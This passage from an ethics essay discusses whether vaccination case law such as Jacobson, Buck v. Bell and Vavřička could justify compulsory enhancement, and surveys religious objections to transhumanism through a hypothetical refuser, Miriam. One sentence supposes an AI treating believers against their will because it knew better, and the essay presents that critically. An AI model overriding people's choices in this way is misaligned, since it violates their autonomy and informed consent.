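In 1927, however, the same court relied on *Jacobson* in *Buck v. Bell*, which allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes." Virginia wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and historians have since found little reason to think that Buck had any intellectual disability. *Jacobson* concerned a five-dollar fine, yet within 22 years it was used to justify forced surgery, which is a reason for caution in applying the vaccination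 cases to enhancement.

In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a legal duty to vaccinate children against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička had refused to have his two teenagers vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus, and the authorities ordered him to pay about 110 euros in a fine and costs. The other applicants were children that nursery schools had turned away or removed. The judges found no violation of the right to private life. They stressed that Czech law did not let anyone vaccinate by force, that the authorities could impose the fine only once, and that unvaccinated children could still attend primary school. They regarded exclusion from nursery as protection for young children, not punishment.

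The judges relied heavily on social solidarity. They thought a state could ask people for whom vaccination carried only a remote risk to be vaccinated for the sake of the few children who couldn't be. The Czech government estimated that, of about 100,000 children vaccinated each year, five or six suffered serious and potentially lifelong harm. Solidarity doesn't explain why the tetanus vaccine was required, because tetanus doesn't pass from person to person. For that vaccine, the judges relied on the child's own need for protection, which wouldn't justify compelling a competent adult.

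Vavřička also appealed to freedom of conscience, but the Strasbourg judges rejected this part of his case. He had told the Czech Constitutional Court that his objections were mainly about health. Czech law allows objections of conscience in exceptional cases. The authorities consider how consistent and credible the objector is, how urgent his reasons are, and how much danger his refusal poses to others.

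These cases would support compulsory enhancement only if refusing it put others in serious danger and widespread use reduced that danger. The enhancement would also have to be safe, with exemptions for people it might harm. Miriam's case is far from meeting these conditions because her ageing is not contagious. A treatment that stopped healthy people from spreading a deadly virus might meet them.

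Moral enhancement, a treatment that makes people behave better, is a more controversial candidate. In a 2008 paper, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that if safe moral enhancements ever existed, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory, like education or fluoride in drinking water. They feared that advances in technology would let a few malicious people kill millions, and pointed out that the people who most needed the treatment would be the least likely to want it. Savulescu would not force blood on a Witness, but her refusal endangers only herself. If Persson and Savulescu are right about the danger, refusing moral enhancement could resemble refusing a smallpox vaccine during an outbreak. But moral enhancement might change a refuser's opinion of having received it, so her later approval would be poor evidence that treating her was right. *Jacobson* and *Vavřička*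 would support a modest fine or exclusion from certain places, but not treatment by force.

### What religious bodies object to

The Catholic Church published two major documents in 2026 that criticise transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome biological limits, including death. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, published the first, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), in March. According to Aleteia's *Vatican warns against tech superhuman myth* (2026), the theologians warn that transhumanists often have an uncritical faith in progress and subtly reject the human condition as it is. Piro's *Humanity's future lies in relationship, not technology* describes their alternative, which is to regard life as an "integral vocation" in which people share responsibility toward each other and toward God.

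Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May in the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, which is a letter of high teaching authority. Its chapter on technology discusses transhumanism and human limits. According to CommBox's summary, *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, he sees limits as a basic part of being human and not as defects to eliminate. He also rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern." An AI that treated believers against their will because it knew better would be acting on that assumption.

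An earlier pope, Benedict XVI, accepted in his 2007 encyclical *Spe Salvi* that people want to postpone death for as long as possible, but he thought living forever in our present condition would be monotonous and eventually unbearable. He added that postponing death more or less indefinitely would put the earth and humanity in an impossible situation.

Some Protestants have raised related objections. In 2019, the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm published a statement of principles on AI, signed by many American evangelicals. The signers welcomed AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat illness. But they denied that death and disease, which they attribute to the Fall, can ultimately be eradicated apart from Jesus Christ, and they rejected the view that medical AI is a way to improve or complete human beings.

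| Objection | Who makes it | Miriam's closest version | Could evidence refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits are part of being human | Leo XIV | D or E | No |
| Life is a vocation with duties to God | International Theological Commission | C | No |
| Transhumanists trust progress uncritically | International Theological Commission | A, in part | Partly |
| Endless life would become unbearable | Benedict XVI | A and E | Partly |
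| Postponing death indefinitely would overwhelm the earth | Benedict XVI | A | Largely |
| Only Christ can finally end death | Evangelical statement | C | No |
| Medicine should not try to complete human beings | Evangelical statement | C or E | No |

Four of these seven objections are moral, religious or metaphysical claims that no experiment could refute. The other three are at least partly predictions. If people who had lived to 200 still enjoyed their lives, that would count against Benedict's view of long lives, though he could reply that 200 years is nothing compared with eternity. Leo's claim about limits is close to version D, but Miriam in version D thinks the treatment would replace her with someone else, while someone who agrees with Leo could expect to survive it as a diminished version of herself.

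These objections all concern the aims of enhancement or the outlook behind it. They don't by themselves show that a believer must refuse a particular drug, so a Catholic Miriam who said her church forbade her treatment might be in version B. If she said instead that her church had taught her to value a limited life, and that she now valued it herself, she would be in version E, and a bishop's letter permitting the drug wouldn't change her mind.

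Jehovah's Witnesses stress that they love life and want the best medical care available. But a rule about blood can also affect an enhancement it was not written to address. Until September 2026, official doctrine would have required a Witness to refuse anti-ageing transfusions of donated plasma, even if she wanted to live to 150. Under the current doctrine, she could decide according to her conscience.

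### If most people accept

Miriam could refuse enhancement and go on living much as people do now, but that would become harder if nearly everyone else accepted it. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American adults said they would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120, so refusers might begin as a majority. But attitudes could change quickly once people saw their neighbours healthy at 110. If most people then lived to 170, dying at 86 would seem as early as dying at about 40 does today.

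The treatment might also stop being an enhancement, because an enhancement takes a healthy person beyond the normal range, and that range would have moved. Doctors might come to see untreated ageing as an illness, and Miriam's refusal would then look much more like a Witness's refusal of blood. She would die while her friends were still in their prime, and her decision would be harder to accept, especially if it rested on a mistake about dementia.

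The case for protecting her would also be stronger. Refusers would be a shrinking minority, and employers might not want to train someone who would retire decades before everyone else. Miriam's exclusion could last the rest of her life, whereas the children's exclusion in *Vavřička* ended when they started primary school. If she accepted the treatment only because nobody would hire her without it, her choice would be little freer than that of a Witness who refuses blood because her family would shun her. Honouring her refusal would then require both leaving her untreated and making sure she could still earn a living and take part in ordinary life.

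Yet the more her case resembled a transfusion, the more directly existing law would protect her, because competent adults may refuse transfusions even when they will die without them. Jonah's position would change more, because a judge who would now leave his treatment to his mother might then see him as a child facing death at half the usual age. If the treatment couldn't wait until he was 18, the judge would have much the same reason to order it as to order a transfusion.
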